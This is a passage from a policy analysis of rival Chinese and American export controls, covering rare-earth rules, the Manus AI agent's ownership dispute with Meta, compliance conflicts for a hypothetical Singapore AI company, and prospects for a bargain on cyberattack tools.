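A companion announcement controlled the know-how. It counted investment, exhibitions, teaching, joint research, consulting and employment as ways to export technology, along with sales and licences, but exempted public knowledge and basic research. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to rare-earth production abroad without permission. For example, a retired Chinese engineer would have needed a licence to advise a magnet factory in Estonia, much as an American engineer has needed one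 since 2022 to help an advanced Chinese chip factory.

| Point | Chinese rare-earth rules of October 2025 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content in foreign products | From 0.1 percent of value | Above 25 percent in general, above 10 percent for embargoed states, no minimum for some items |
| Foreign products made with domestic know-how | Listed rare-earth items | Items that a version of the direct product rule specifies |
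| Foreign products made with domestic machines | Not covered by the technology test | Covered if the machine is essential and derives from specified American technology |
| Onward sales | Licence for listed Chinese items | Licence for items subject to the EAR where the destination or user requires it |
| Help from citizens abroad | Licence for rare-earth production | Licence for work such as supporting advanced Chinese chip factories |
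| Exempt countries | None | Many partners, depending on the rule |
| Likely refusals | Foreign military users and companies on Chinese control lists | Depends on the rule, often Chinese advanced computing and military users |
| Status in December 2026 | Suspended | Mostly in force |

The Chinese rules covered AI through the buyer's intended use of rare earths. MOFCOM said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer, or for developing AI with potential military uses. China could thus respond to American controls on chipmaking machines by restricting the magnets and metals used in them.

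The Chinese technology test, like the American one, is hard to enforce. A customs laboratory can check a magnet for dysprosium, but it cannot establish where the factory learned to make magnets. China's claim of jurisdiction would have been most effective against companies that feared losing their next shipment of Chinese metal.

MOFCOM's tests for foreign-made products were due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended the package before then. The suspension came a week after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and was to last until 10 November 2026. The United States also suspended a rule of 29 September that had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended its suspension to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026)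 reported that Washington and Beijing had both formalised an extension of their truce. The Chinese extension also covers lithium battery technology, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) linked the extension to talks on a broader trade deal.

Other controls remain. Exporters have needed licences for seven other rare earths since April 2025. The catalogue has long prohibited exports of know-how for separating rare earths, and MOFCOM added know-how for making magnets in December 2023. The suspension therefore means foreign factories don't have to seek Beijing's approval for their own products, but it gives them little new access to Chinese methods. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China has separately paused a near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony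 to the United States until 27 January 2027.

MOFCOM has also kept applying its law abroad in narrower ways. On 22 June 2026 it added ten American organisations to its control list, with a prohibition that, according to the consultancy Timewell, applies to suppliers in "any country or region". Two days later it expanded a system for reporting breaches of its controls on strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. If the rare-earth tests return in January, MOFCOM will have more ways to detect violations than it had when it wrote them.

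### How Manus left, and what Beijing did

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company launched Manus in March 2025, began presenting itself as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. On 29 December, the American company Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

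The founders took their experience to Singapore, and Meta then bought the company that employed them, so the know-how could be transferred without anyone sending a controlled file to California. An American or British export control would also have had trouble covering these events, since founders may emigrate and companies may be sold, and neither resembles shipping an item.

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the sale and blocked the deal in spring 2026 on national security grounds. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had separated its data from Manus's and told staff to phase out the product, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August and asked affected users to back up their work, because it would delete some data created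 since the purchase. *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the founders were running the company again by early September.

Beijing thus used Chinese law to undo the sale of a Singapore company to an American one. Its leverage probably came more from the people and businesses involved than from any claim over the software. The founders had ties in China, and Meta earned about 11 percent of its 2024 revenue from advertisers based there. A Singapore company with no Chinese founders, staff or investors would have been much harder to pressure.

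The authorities could reverse the change of ownership but could not erase what people had learned. Meta's engineers had at least some months to study how Manus worked, and deleting users' files does not remove that knowledge. How much they learned is not public. The founders' experience also remains in Singapore, where Manus has its headquarters. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the ownership as unsettled and mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent the largest shareholder, which would return some control to China but would not bring the people back.

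Announcement No. 48 looks partly like a response to this case, since it requires registration when control of a listed technology passes to someone outside China. MOFCOM could now learn of a similar move when a company shifts its ownership to Singapore, rather than after the sale. But a consumer agent like Manus would have to register only if its methods met the draft's criteria, and the founders could still leave China without the company and build a new product from memory.

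### A Singapore company with technology from both sides

Manus also shows how easily a company comes to depend on technology from both the United States and China. When it launched, its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

Suppose an independent company in Singapore has 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its own data centre and wants to license an unpublished Chinese model with 2.5 trillion weights, along with the method for training it further. Suppose also that MOFCOM adopts the draft catalogue unchanged and lets the rare-earth rules return in January.

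| What happens | Under American law | Under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| The company buys more advanced chips | The exporter needs a licence for Singapore | No licence |
| The Chinese developer delivers the model and the method | No licence | The developer needs a licence |
| The company sells answers from the model to an Indonesian bank | No licence | No licence |
| The company rents 1,000 of its chips to the Chinese developer | The company needs a licence | No licence, but a refusal may bring a lawsuit |
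| The company sends the training method to a lab in California | No licence | No general re-export rule, but the developer's licence or contract may forbid it |
| The company sells robots with Chinese magnets to an American weapons maker | No licence | A licence may be needed, with refusal likely |

Most of these duties are cumulative and don't conflict. If the developer gets its Chinese licence and the chip exporter gets its American one, the company can run the model lawfully. If either government refuses, the company loses business but breaks no law. But either government can now stop the project for reasons that the other may never learn.

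Renting out the chips is different because a thousand H100s exceed the American threshold, so the Singapore company must stop serving the Chinese developer unless BIS grants a licence. But a Chinese law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets a company harmed in this way sue in a Chinese court. If the court treated the American rule as such a measure, the Singapore company could owe damages in China for obeying it. If the company kept the contract, BIS could cut off its chips. John Brown and Dresser France were in a similar position in 1982, but their own governments ordered them to deliver, whereas the Singapore company might get no protection from its own government.

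Due diligence can create a second contradiction. BIS expects data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but Chinese data law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without approval. The Singapore company's Shanghai office might therefore hold records that BIS asks for but that it cannot legally hand over without approval.

The least visible problem is mixing know-how from the two countries. Suppose the company's engineers combine the Chinese training method with controlled American documents on designing AI chips. If the American share were large enough, the company could need an American licence to send the result to Shenzhen, and the Chinese developer's contract might bar the company from sending it to California. The company might then be unable to share the result lawfully with either supplier. Its best protection is to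 keep the two sets of documents, and ideally the two teams, separate, but it then loses much of the benefit of having both.

How seriously a company takes either threat will depend on what it needs to buy next. A company that must replace its chips every few years will probably obey Washington first, while a maker of electric motors, which needs Chinese magnets, will worry more about Beijing. Chinese AI models give MOFCOM less leverage than magnets do, because a company can keep running weights it already has and can usually find another model.

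### Whether two systems make a bargain easier

The trade truce is the best evidence that rival controls can be traded for each other. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China gave up its rare-earth tests. Objections had not made either side withdraw. The draft AI catalogue may also be meant for bargaining, since it appeared less than four weeks before the truce was due to lapse. MOFCOM, however, calls it routine and says it targets no country.

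But the two governments each agreed to lift controls in return for the other doing the same, and coordination would require them to keep some. A truce of this kind also does little to loosen controls on know-how, because a government that allows a training method to be exported cannot take it back if talks fail. An official who expects the truce to break down therefore has a reason to exclude know-how from it.

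Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use, under two policies. If Washington let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the American lead would fall from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. If it enforced its controls strictly and stopped licensing one class of chip to China, the lead in 2027 would be twelve times instead of six. Both sides therefore have a lot at stake, which makes access to chips a more likely subject of negotiation than training methods. Rhodium Group expects neither policy to prevail fully, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

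Having two systems also makes a broad agreement harder. Each government now has companies, officials and foreign partners organised around its own list, and each fears that the other would use a common regime to slow it down. To draw up a shared list of AI methods, each side would also have to describe techniques that the other may not know.

A narrow agreement on tools for cyberattack is easier to imagine. American law already controls know-how for developing intrusion software, and China proposes to prohibit exports of AI methods for generating malicious code. MOFCOM's spokesperson justified this partly by the risk that such methods could reach criminals or other non-state groups, which American officials also fear. If, for example, labs in both countries know a dangerous method, and each country's labs have a 60 percent chance of leaking it within a year, the method has a 16 percent chance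 of staying out of criminal hands. That chance rises to 38 percent if one country cuts its risk of a leak to 5 percent, and to 90 percent if both do.

Each government could keep its controls on the other and would not need to share the method. It would only have to stop its own companies from selling or publishing such tools, and to believe that the other government was doing the same. The difficult part is believing this, because both countries' intelligence services want the tools for themselves.
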